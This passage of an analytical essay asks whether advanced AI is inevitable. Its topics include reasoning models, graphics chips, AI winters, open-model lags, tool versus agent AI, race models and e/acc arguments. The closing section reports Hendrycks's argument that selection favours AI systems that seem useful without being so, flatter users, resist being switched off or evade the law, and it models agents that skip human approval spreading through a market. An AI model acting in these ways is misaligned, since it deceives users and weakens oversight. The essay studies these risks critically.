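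But neural networks came to dominate AI research only after 2012. The method was available for a quarter of a century before it had its largest effects, so its repeated discovery is better evidence that capable AI would arrive than evidence of when it would arrive.

Reasoning models are a more recent but less clear-cut case. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It did not publish the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, on 20 January 2025, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, described a similar approach that week. DeepSeek was not simply copying, because in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it had published the learning algorithm it later used for R1. But both companies had seen that OpenAI's approach worked before they finished their own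 models.

This method made progress much faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. Without the method, the best score would therefore have risen by about 8 points less in a year, which is equal to seven months of progress at the faster rate. That probably overstates the loss, since companies with no reasoning models to work on would have put more effort into the older kind.

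### Chips made for video games

Barnett and colleagues estimate that computing power first made a model like GPT-4 possible around 2020. Much of that power came from a type of chip that companies had originally developed to draw video game graphics.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this kind of luck the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks won it because running one requires the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, which graphics chips were built to do for drawing scenes. An ordinary processor handles only a few numbers at a time. In 2012 a team at Google used a thousand machines, with 16,000 processor cores in total, to train a network that learned to recognise cats in video images. The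 next year Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

The transformer, the network design behind GPT-4 and most of its rivals, benefited from the same luck. Its inventors at Google stressed in 2017 that it could process all the words of a passage at once during training, whereas the leading designs of the time had to process them one at a time. Chipmakers have since designed hardware specifically for neural networks, which makes it harder for a different approach to compete. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard, also at Google, reported that an unusual kind of network ran poorly on existing chips because engineers had tuned the software for the standard kinds.

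Without video games, these chips would probably have come later and cost more. They would very likely still have appeared, because engineers were already building highly parallel computers for scientific work in the 1980s. Hooker's argument is stronger against the claim that AI had to take its present form. Nobody knows whether an approach that runs badly on graphics chips would have worked better after the same decades of investment. Similarly, in Arthur's model of competing technologies, nobody finds out how good the losing technology would have become.

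The computing power needed for a given level of ability depends on the methods people know, so 2020 is not a fixed starting date either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 21 septillion (2.1 × 10²⁵) arithmetic operations to train GPT-4. DeepSeek used less than a sixth as many to train its V3 model of December 2024, which scores 133 on the index, compared with 126 for the first version of GPT-4. If researchers had discovered the methods of 2024 earlier, enough computing power to train such a model would have been available before 2020. It is uncertain how much earlier they could have discovered these methods, since they learned many of them by experimenting on large computers.

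### The AI winters

Funding for AI research has also risen and fallen. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and support for it collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning assessment of AI for the British government, which then cut AI funding at most universities. American military funding also shrank in the mid-1970s. It recovered in the 1980s, when companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and a second slump followed. People in the field call these slumps AI winters.

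The AI winters are evidence against the view that competition keeps AI research going at full strength. For long periods, neural networks in particular did not bring the returns that the argument for inevitability requires. Academics on grants did much of the work out of curiosity, and from 2004 a Canadian research institute supported a small group under Hinton when the subject was unfashionable. But the research never stopped. Werbos wrote his thesis during the first winter, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, an influential network design for handling sequences.

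The AI winters probably delayed AI by less time than they lasted. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, rebuilt a network that LeCun and others had used in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original took three days to train on a workstation, and his laptop needed about 90 seconds. When he added techniques discovered since, the network made about 60 per cent fewer errors on the same data. To do much better, he would have needed more data and a larger network, which a computer of 1989 could not have handled. So steadier funding might have produced the better techniques sooner, but it would not by itself have produced the computers to exploit them fully. It might also have led someone to build specialised chips earlier, but nobody knows how large that effect would have been.

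### How quickly rivals catch up

If another developer soon matches every advance, no single developer seems essential. Several analyses measure how long this takes, mostly by comparing open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which people can use only through the company's service. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson made one such comparison for Epoch AI in May 2026. Two other analyses overlap with theirs. *How far behind are open models* covers 17 tests and takes almost all its data from the dataset behind Epoch AI's index, while *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* relies on one of those 17 tests. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones.

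| Follower | Leader | Lag | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (open) | GPT-4 | More than a year | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* |
| DeepSeek R1 (open), on several tests | o1-preview | 4.3 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Best open models, January to May 2026 | Best closed models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open models in 2026, on public tests | Best closed models | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
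| Best open models in 2026, on private tests | Best closed models | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | Best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure is generous to open models, because Edwards and Emberson count an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If they instead require the open model to have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. They add that it may be longer still, because open models do worse on tests whose questions are secret and because companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* mentions that secret tests can also underrate open models, since testers often reach them through outside providers, and faults in the providers' set-up can lower the scores. It also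 finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

Turnover is faster among the leaders. GPT-4 held the top score on Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, seventeen models led, including Claude 3 Opus, and they typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but at least three of those changes were from one OpenAI model to another. In one of these, in October 2025, GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 by about half a point, which is far less than the uncertainty in either score.

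### A world without one laboratory

A four-month lag behind the leading laboratory measures how long it takes to follow that laboratory, which may differ from the delay the world would have suffered if it had never existed. Suppose ten approaches to a problem look equally promising, only one works, and a laboratory needs four months to try each. Once a rival has shown which one works, the laboratory catches up in four months. Without that rival, it would need 22 months on average if it tried the approaches in random order. But if ten laboratories had each chosen a different approach, one would have succeeded in four months anyway. An observer who sees only the lag cannot tell these situations apart.

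Followers get more from leaders than the knowledge that something works. They can read what a leader publishes, hire its staff, and train their own models on its models' answers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists this last practice, called distillation, as one way that Chinese and open developers might keep up. *On Inevitability* points out that the leading companies are not independent of one another either, since they share researchers and methods. Each also spends so much partly because its rivals are making progress.

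This suggests that losing a laboratory would have delayed progress by more than the lag. But its researchers and investors would have gone elsewhere, perhaps to a competitor, which would have reduced the delay. The delay also depends on when the laboratory is lost. If OpenAI had closed in June 2026, its competitors would already have known most of what they needed, and the short lags would be a fair guide to the delay. If nobody had founded it in 2015, the lags between models released after 2023 would be almost useless as a guide, because the companies that followed it might have had different plans or might not have existed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for instance.

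### Choices that people did not make for profit

Drago believes particular choices changed AI's history considerably. He argues that Google did not maximise its profits by publishing the transformer paper. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. Most people inside OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed when the company released it in November 2022. He concludes that such decisions brought general intelligence decades closer.

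They do show that people advanced AI for reasons other than profit. Whether they also changed the date depends on what would have happened otherwise. The transformer paper is probably his best example. If Google had kept the design secret, OpenAI could not have built its GPT models on it when it did. Other researchers were already working on attention, the mechanism at the heart of the design, and might have found something similar, but that would have taken time.

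Donations funded OpenAI at its start but did not pay for GPT-4. Donors pledged a billion dollars, and OpenAI says it received about 130 million. In 2019 it set up a company that could pay returns to investors, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars that year. So a non-commercial decision created the laboratory, but within four years the commercial pressure that Barnett and colleagues describe had become the main influence on it.

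OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 three months before it released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT could not have caused GPT-4 to exist. Google had also announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but had held it back from general release. ChatGPT's release showed many more people what such models could do, and this brought more money into the next ones. Someone else would probably have made a popular chatbot before long, but a delay of a year or two would have pushed back everything that this money paid for.

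Drago supports his estimate of "decades" by pointing out that experts' forecasts of the time left until general AI have shrunk tenfold since 2020. This is weak evidence. Experts may have shortened their forecasts because AI turned out to be easier to build than they had thought, in which case it would have been just as easy if Google had kept its paper secret.

### Agents or tools

The main dispute about the form of AI is over the choice between a tool, which gives a person information to act on, and an agent, which acts by itself. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who proposed the distinction as a way to make AI safer, used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It calculates the best route and displays it, but the driver can ignore it. An agent would calculate the route in the same way and then drive the car along it.

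The best-known argument that tools will lose to agents is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. Gwern thinks agents have two advantages. The economic one is that they don't have to wait for a person to approve each action. If a task takes an hour, including six minutes of checking by a person, and an AI does the rest ten times as fast, the whole task takes 11.4 minutes. Removing the person would then save six minutes, while buying an infinitely fast AI would save only 5.4. However much the AI improves, the task will never take less than six minutes with the person still checking. In high-frequency trading, where firms compete over tiny fractions of a second, no profitable firm can keep many people in the loop. Gwern links this to the collapse of Knight Capital, an American firm whose trading software ran out of control in 2012 and lost it more than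 400 million dollars within an hour.

Acting also helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, run an experiment, look something up, or spend longer on a hard question. Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice. The proof holds for the best possible agent, but not necessarily for one that a company can afford to train, and Gwern makes it conditional on having enough data. Language models gained most of their early ability by predicting existing text, without acting. Gwern replies that people wrote that text while pursuing goals, and that GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

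Barnett and colleagues expect, on economic grounds, that AI will fully replace workers in the long run, though they accept that it will mostly assist people while its abilities are limited. They use cleaning as an example. A vacuum cleaner helps a cleaner work faster, but somebody still has to be in every room, whereas a thousand humanoid robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

AI companies might also end up making agents without intending to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training an AI to be effective tends to make it more driven, even if its engineers want it to stay docile. A company could also assemble an agent out of tools, for example by having one program propose business plans, another predict their profits, and a third turn the plan with the highest predicted profit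 into instructions. A person could do any of these steps, but would be the slowest part of the system.

### When a person still adds something

Whether a human reviewer is worth keeping depends on accuracy as well as speed. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and the reviewer corrects 60 of them but overrules 10 correct decisions. Together they make 50 mistakes, half as many as the AI alone. If a better AI makes only 10 mistakes, and the reviewer corrects 6 but still overrules 10 correct decisions, together they make 14, and the company would do better without the reviewer.

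Gwern describes how the human role shrank in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves that the computer suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner. A lawyer or a nurse knows things about a client or patient that nobody has written down, and someone has to answer for the result. People may therefore take much longer to become a burden in such work, and laws that require a human decision can delay this further.

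Drago's case for assistive AI relies on the market. He argues that people whose jobs are under threat will pay for tools that keep them competitive, and that they far outnumber the companies seeking to automate. More customers would mean faster feedback and falling costs, as happened with solar panels. He also hopes for AI that excels at a single problem, like the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and for personal models that use their owners' knowledge, which his own company is developing. He admits that assistive AI could fail if automation comes first, because people who have lost their incomes cannot buy it.

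### What people used in 2025 and 2026

Most people who talked to chatbots in 2025 used them as tools. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified 49 per cent of messages as requests for information or advice and 40 per cent as requests for work, such as a draft, that the user could use or discard.

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that businesses using its Claude models through their own software handed over a whole task in 77 per cent of uses, compared with about half of conversations in its chat product. The share of chat conversations in which people gave an instruction and left Claude to carry it out had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in eight months. This looked like the shift from tools to agents that Gwern predicted, but by November collaborative use of the chat product was again more common than handing over whole tasks, at 52 per cent to 45.

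Programmers have gone furthest in using agents. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, because they had stopped checking every action and instead watched for trouble. This removes much of the bottleneck of human review while keeping a person involved. Across the agents that its business customers had built, Anthropic estimated that a person was still involved in some way in 73 per cent of actions. Anthropic sells these products and classified the data itself, and models have improved since, so the figures describe early 2026 at best.

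Some users deliberately choose AI that works more like a tool. In a comment on *How far behind are open models*, one programmer with access to a leading Claude model says they sometimes use a much weaker open model because it needs close supervision, which helps them keep understanding the code.

Drago is right that assistants can sell alongside agents, though Barnett and colleagues can answer that they expected this for as long as AI's abilities were limited. Drago's hope that sales of assistants will pay for a different kind of AI has less support, because the same AI can be both an assistant and an agent. Claude, for example, answers questions in a chat window, and it also edits files and runs commands when a programmer lets it. A customer who pays for advice therefore helps to pay for the next agent, and a company can turn its assistant into an agent just by giving it more permissions.

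## How can competition bring about something that almost nobody wants?

Someone who pays for a chatbot's advice may help to fund AI agents without wanting them. The argument for inevitability relies on a stronger version of this effect. It assumes that even if nearly everyone would rather stop, people will keep searching for more capable AI and no ban will permanently block every route to it. Its defenders usually justify both assumptions by arguing that whoever stops will lose to competitors who carry on.

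### How farming replaced foraging

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi compares such a future with the one that the dominant actors would have picked if they could have chosen the world's course before the competition began. The difference has to be large and lasting, but the future need not be bad. A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied does not count, because the parties chose it. Competition that someone set up on purpose, such as politicians competing for votes, does not count either.

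His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so their land supported more people. When growing populations led the two groups to fight over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the hunter-gatherers they replaced. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody made the decision, and Stone Age people had no way to decide such a thing together.

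Assadi presents this account as plausible, not settled. If it is right, a practice can spread even though it makes the people who follow it worse off, as long as it makes their group better at taking and holding land. Each step may still have benefited someone. A family that sowed a field may have eaten better that year, and the crowding and disease came later.

### Groups that choose badly lose ground

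In 2015 Allan Dafoe gave this mechanism a general form, which he called "military–economic adaptationism". People can use a new technology, ignore it or adapt it to their own purposes, but some of these choices make a group richer or stronger in war. Once one group makes such a choice, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, the others eventually have to adopt the technology or lose their resources to the group that did. Either way, the technology spreads. Competition therefore keeps societies to a narrow range of paths, even though individuals decide freely at every point.

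Dafoe treats this as one case of a wider theory, "sociotechnical selectionism", in which people try out many combinations of machines and institutions and only some survive. The selection need not come from war or trade, so the theory can also cover the cases that social constructivists study, such as the early bicycle.

A small advantage takes a long time to show. Suppose 1 per cent of the people in a region belong to groups with a new practice, and these groups grow 1 per cent a year faster than the rest. After 70 years they make up 2 per cent of the population. Someone who lived through those 70 years would probably have noticed only that different people did different things. After 500 years the share is 59 per cent, and after 1,000 years it is 99.5 per cent. This is why determinism holds better at large scales and over long periods. A single village can keep a custom that puts it at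 a disadvantage for generations, but a continent of competing villages is less likely to.

The speed also depends on the size of the advantage. In the example, the new groups take about 460 years to reach half the population. If they grew 10 per cent a year faster than the rest, they would take only 48. So anyone who uses this mechanism to support a claim about AI that specifies a date has to show that the advantage from AI is large.

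Dafoe thinks that competition and similar forces can also undo deliberate efforts to change course. His example is Germany and Japan, whose economies recovered from the Second World War in less than a decade and then roughly resumed their pre-war growth paths. Some critics object that calling AGI inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine AI differently. Dafoe answers that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what they can change, or they will waste their energy on changes the system resists. That is sound advice, but it does not show that AGI is one of the things they cannot change.

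Many of the usual examples come from war. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can assume determinism without saying so, especially when writing about "revolutions" in warfare. Drago's complaint about circular reasoning also applies if the only evidence that a technology gave an advantage is that its users won. A fair test needs a measure of competitive pressure that does not depend on the result.

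### Rivalry between states and the spread of technology

Milner and Solstad use such a measure in *Technological Change and the International System* to study why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They theorise that states face more disputes when power is spread evenly among them, which makes falling behind more dangerous. In their formal model, a government weighs this danger against the wishes of firms that would lose business to a new technology. As the danger grows, the government supports the technology more, and the firms become less willing to pay to oppose it because they too would suffer if the country lost a dispute.

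To test the theory, Milner and Solstad followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They added about 16,000 observations to an existing dataset. For each country and technology, they calculated the yearly growth in the number of units per person. They stopped counting once a technology was out of date, so a country sending fewer telegrams after getting telephones would not appear to be falling behind. They measured the concentration of power using each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use.

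Adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. A fall of one standard deviation in concentration, a typical amount of variation, went with a rise in average growth from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. At the higher rate, the number of units per person doubles in about 12 years instead of 16. This difference in growth was larger than the one associated with a similar change in a country's political regime, or with war or civil war. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a dispute with another country, the relationship became about 20 per cent stronger.

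These figures rest on less evidence than the 82,567 observations in the main analysis suggest. Every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so there are only 188 yearly values to compare, and the score changes slowly. Anything else that changed over the same decades could account for part of the result. Milner and Solstad tried many other specifications and found that changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. They accept that such a test cannot establish cause and effect.

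Sweden's railways offer a closer look at causes. By 1853 Sweden's parliament had been rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts had failed. Opponents warned that trains might spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out that October, and parliament soon approved large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Their military value was already well known, but defence now seemed more urgent. In the early 1870s almost 15 per cent of government revenue went on building railways. However, the measured concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, so the shock of a war between great powers, even one fought more than a thousand miles away, may have mattered more than the gradual change in the balance of power.

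The Swedish case fits the fourth premise of the argument for inevitability, because foreign rivalry broke down a barrier that domestic politics had kept in place for a generation. But the study as a whole is about the adoption of existing technologies. Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention for these twenty technologies. Their results therefore give reason to expect rivalry to spread advanced AI once somebody has it, but little support for the claim that rivalry will produce it.

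They also suggest that the pressure can weaken when a few states hold most of the power, because those states find it easier to restrict a technology together. The United States and the Soviet Union did this during the Cold War, when they cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology.

### Why each side builds

A small table can show the reasoning behind such a rivalry. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to build advanced AI, and the numbers rate the outcome for each rival, with higher numbers being better.

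| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A builds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. So A does better by building, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both build and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they would have got if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

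Fear of B is only part of the problem, because A would gain by building even if it were certain that B would hold back. A promise to hold back doesn't help unless breaking it carries a penalty. If the two sides were governments deciding whether to enforce a ban on AI, each would be tempted to let its own companies carry on. The same table therefore supports both the premise that the search continues and the premise that no barrier lasts.

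The result depends only on the order of the numbers, not their exact values. Each side has to prefer building alone to both holding back, both holding back to both building, and both building to holding back alone. With a different order, holding back can be stable, so the table applies to AI only if the people in charge rank the outcomes this way. They may not, since a government that thought advanced AI would probably escape its control might not want to be the first to have it.

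### A race in which caution costs speed

Rivals who both build AI still have to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision for *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

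A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care which team succeeds when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real situation at the time, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams choose the same level of safety, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

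Now suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. This costs it ε/*n*. The teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

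*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

In the formula, extra teams increase the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while cutting corners improves its chances by just as much as before. Enmity increases the risk because it makes losing worse. A high μ reduces the risk because skill then decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners.

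Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
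| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which surprised the researchers. When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions until the runner-up has no reason to try to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead is dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the risks. A disaster then usually requires all the teams to be fairly weak, since otherwise a strong and careful team would win.

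This leads to an exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. If skill matters enough, an extra team can make the race safer by raising the chance that a highly capable team takes part. With μ at 4, *e* at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five.

None of the teams wants the risk they create together. With five teams, *e* and μ both equal to 1, and no information, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has a one in five chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If they all took full precautions, each would have the same chance of winning, but its expected payoff would be 0.2, five times as much. But any team could then gain by cutting its safety a little, and the others would follow.

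The model adds to the two-player table by showing that competition can make AI more dangerous than any of its makers would like, even when they all want it to exist. It does not show that anyone will build advanced AI, because its teams cannot stay out of the race. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that only the first AI matters. If customers refused to buy unsafe systems, or if coming second still paid well, teams would have less reason to cut corners.

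### Does physics supply the pressure?

Some writers in effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, argue that the pressure towards advanced AI comes from physics. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, sets out a "physics-first view" of the movement in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He begins with the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings, and extends the idea to whole civilisations. According to a passage quoted in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", which favours larger and smarter civilisations because they are better at finding and using energy.

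England's results are about systems that exchange heat with their surroundings while an outside source keeps supplying them with energy. They build on an earlier theorem that compares the chance that such a system will go through a series of changes with the chance that it will go through the same series backwards. The ratio of the forward chance to the backward chance grows exponentially with the heat the changes release, so a change that releases a lot of heat is very hard to undo.

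In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, the paper the e/acc argument draws on, England and two colleagues use this theorem to compare the chances of different outcomes. Their two examples are a particle hopping around a changing energy landscape and a population with two kinds of self-copying unit. Under some conditions, such a system is likely to end up in an arrangement that it reached by absorbing and releasing a lot of energy. It can then look adapted to its energy source, even without natural selection.

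But the chance of an outcome also depends on how easily the system can reach it. At room temperature and pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, yet diamonds do not turn into graphite on human timescales because the energy barrier is too large. Likewise, even if physics did favour civilisations that use more energy, people would still have to be able and willing to take each step from the present to advanced AI. The thermodynamic argument therefore still needs a separate premise that such a path exists.

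The laws of thermodynamics also give no special role to AI. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and so does a warehouse full of electric heaters using the same amount of power. If releasing heat were what mattered, the heaters would do just as well. A world that banned AI and used the energy for something else would be just as consistent with those laws as a world that built it. Even if civilisations tended to use more and more energy, it would not follow that people ought to help them do so.

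The e/acc writers also expect this process to favour conscious minds. In a passage quoted in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, they say nobody need worry about creating intelligent "zombies", minds without any experience, because these would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. Assadi mentions the opposite possibility, taken from Bostrom, that competition might eliminate conscious experience if it does not help digital minds compete. England's equations cannot settle the disagreement, since they contain no term for consciousness.

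### Why competition may be weaker now

If physics does not supply the pressure, it has to come from competition between people, and the strength of that competition varies. Assadi accepts that modern societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. In an example he admits is controversial, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and pollution from fossil fuels leads to lost working hours and more medical care. Some political constitutions and many features of the world's religions have also lasted a very long time without obviously being the most competitive arrangements available.

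One reason may be that the average person now lives far above subsistence, so societies can give up some competitive advantage for other things they value. Another is that technology changes too fast for selection to spread an advantageous practice widely. In the earlier example, a practice that gave its users a 1 per cent advantage needed about 460 years to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half. If new inventions removed the advantage after 50 years, the practice would have reached only 1.6 per cent.

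Assadi doubts that either condition is permanent. If people can get only so much wealth from a fixed stock of resources, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could then push it back to subsistence. Technological change may also slow or stop. Competing societies would then have time to weed out whatever put them at a disadvantage, and the practices that won might last indefinitely, unless a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders prevented it.

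These arguments are about the distant future. Digital minds that copied themselves, for example, could bring that future closer by making the population grow very quickly. But they would have to exist first, so competition among them cannot explain why anyone would create them. Anyone who claims that competition will force advanced AI into existence within a decade has to rely on the pressures that companies and governments face today, and by Assadi's own account competition may now be unusually weak.

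## Does selection favour AI systems that serve people?

Even weak competition affects which AI systems companies build and keep. The fifth premise of the argument for inevitability is that this pressure rewards something other than human benefit.

### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, makes the fullest case for the premise in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

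The argument begins with three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. A population evolves by natural selection if its members differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. The conditions do not require genes or living things, so they can apply to languages, car designs or web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer, for example, once dominated the browser market but lost its users to better products. Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

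Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. They differ because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers adapt existing models or, when training a new one from scratch, reuse designs and data that worked before. Some systems spread further because more people buy or imitate them.

This shows only that selection will happen. To show that it will produce selfish systems, Hendrycks has to say which traits help a system spread. Some are welcome, such as accuracy and low cost. But a system that only appears useful may sell just as well if its users cannot tell the difference, and a system trained on people's approval may learn to tell them what they want to hear. A system that is hard to switch off will tend to last longer. And an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than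 one told never to break it, so it will sometimes make more money.

Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that lead animals to cooperate would also lead AI systems to cooperate with people. Animals help those who can return the favour, but people would have little to offer a system that did everything better than they did. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI would have far more in common with other AIs than with people. Groups whose members help one another can defeat other groups, but a group of AIs might do better without people. A very intelligent system might also work out what is morally right, but this would protect people only if there are moral truths to discover, those truths are good for people, and the system acts on them.

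Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. On this definition, an AI that takes over someone's job has often behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand.

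Such a broad definition makes Hendrycks's prediction easier to fulfil but less alarming. A system could be selfish in this sense while doing exactly what its owner wants. Selfishness of this kind is enough for the fifth premise, because a system can serve its owner and harm everyone else, but not for his further conclusion that people could lose control of their future.

Hendrycks accepts that his three conditions do not determine how strong the selection will be. Its strength depends on how quickly AI systems change, how many kinds there are, and how fiercely companies and countries compete. He also thinks people can escape the process, and he calls for unprecedented international cooperation to remove the competitive pressure behind it.

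### How an advantage spreads

A simple example shows how selection could work against human control. Suppose a market has cautious AI agents, which wait for a person to approve each important action, and fast agents, which do not. At the start, 99 per cent of agents are cautious. Because fast agents save their owners time, their number grows by 20 per cent a year, while the number of cautious agents grows by 10 per cent.

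After *n* years, there are 1.2ⁿ fast agents for every 99 × 1.1ⁿ cautious ones. The two numbers are equal when (1.2/1.1)ⁿ = 99, so

*n* = ln 99 / ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 53 years.

After about 78 years, nine in ten agents are fast.

The share of cautious agents can fall without anyone switching one off. In the first 53 years it drops from 99 per cent to half, even as their number grows more than 150-fold.

Hendrycks stresses that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, and new versions of software can follow one another quickly. If the agents in the example grew by the same percentages every month, the fast ones would catch up in less than four and a half years.

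A rule that removes fast agents' growth advantage stops their share from rising. Suppose that after 20 years, when 5.4 per cent of agents are fast, a government taxes them just enough to slow their growth to 10 per cent a year, the same rate as other agents. Their share then stays at 5.4 per cent. Inspectors could achieve the same by shutting down one fast agent in twelve each year, since 1.2 × 11/12 = 1.1. If they shut down more than that, the share would fall. Selection therefore does not have to favour fast agents, although a country that acted alone might lose business to countries without such a rule.

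### Breeders and wild animals

In the example, the tax and the inspections change which agents spread. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that people already choose among AI systems in this way. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfish AI follows.

Their main example is dog breeding, which also meets the conditions. Dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. In many breeds, people have chosen meek and obedient dogs, and have killed or refused to breed those that attacked people. This selection has produced the opposite of the selfishness common in the wild.

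Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He uses a broad sense that includes breeding to show that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, but his prediction that they will be selfish relies on a narrower sense in which nobody does the selecting.

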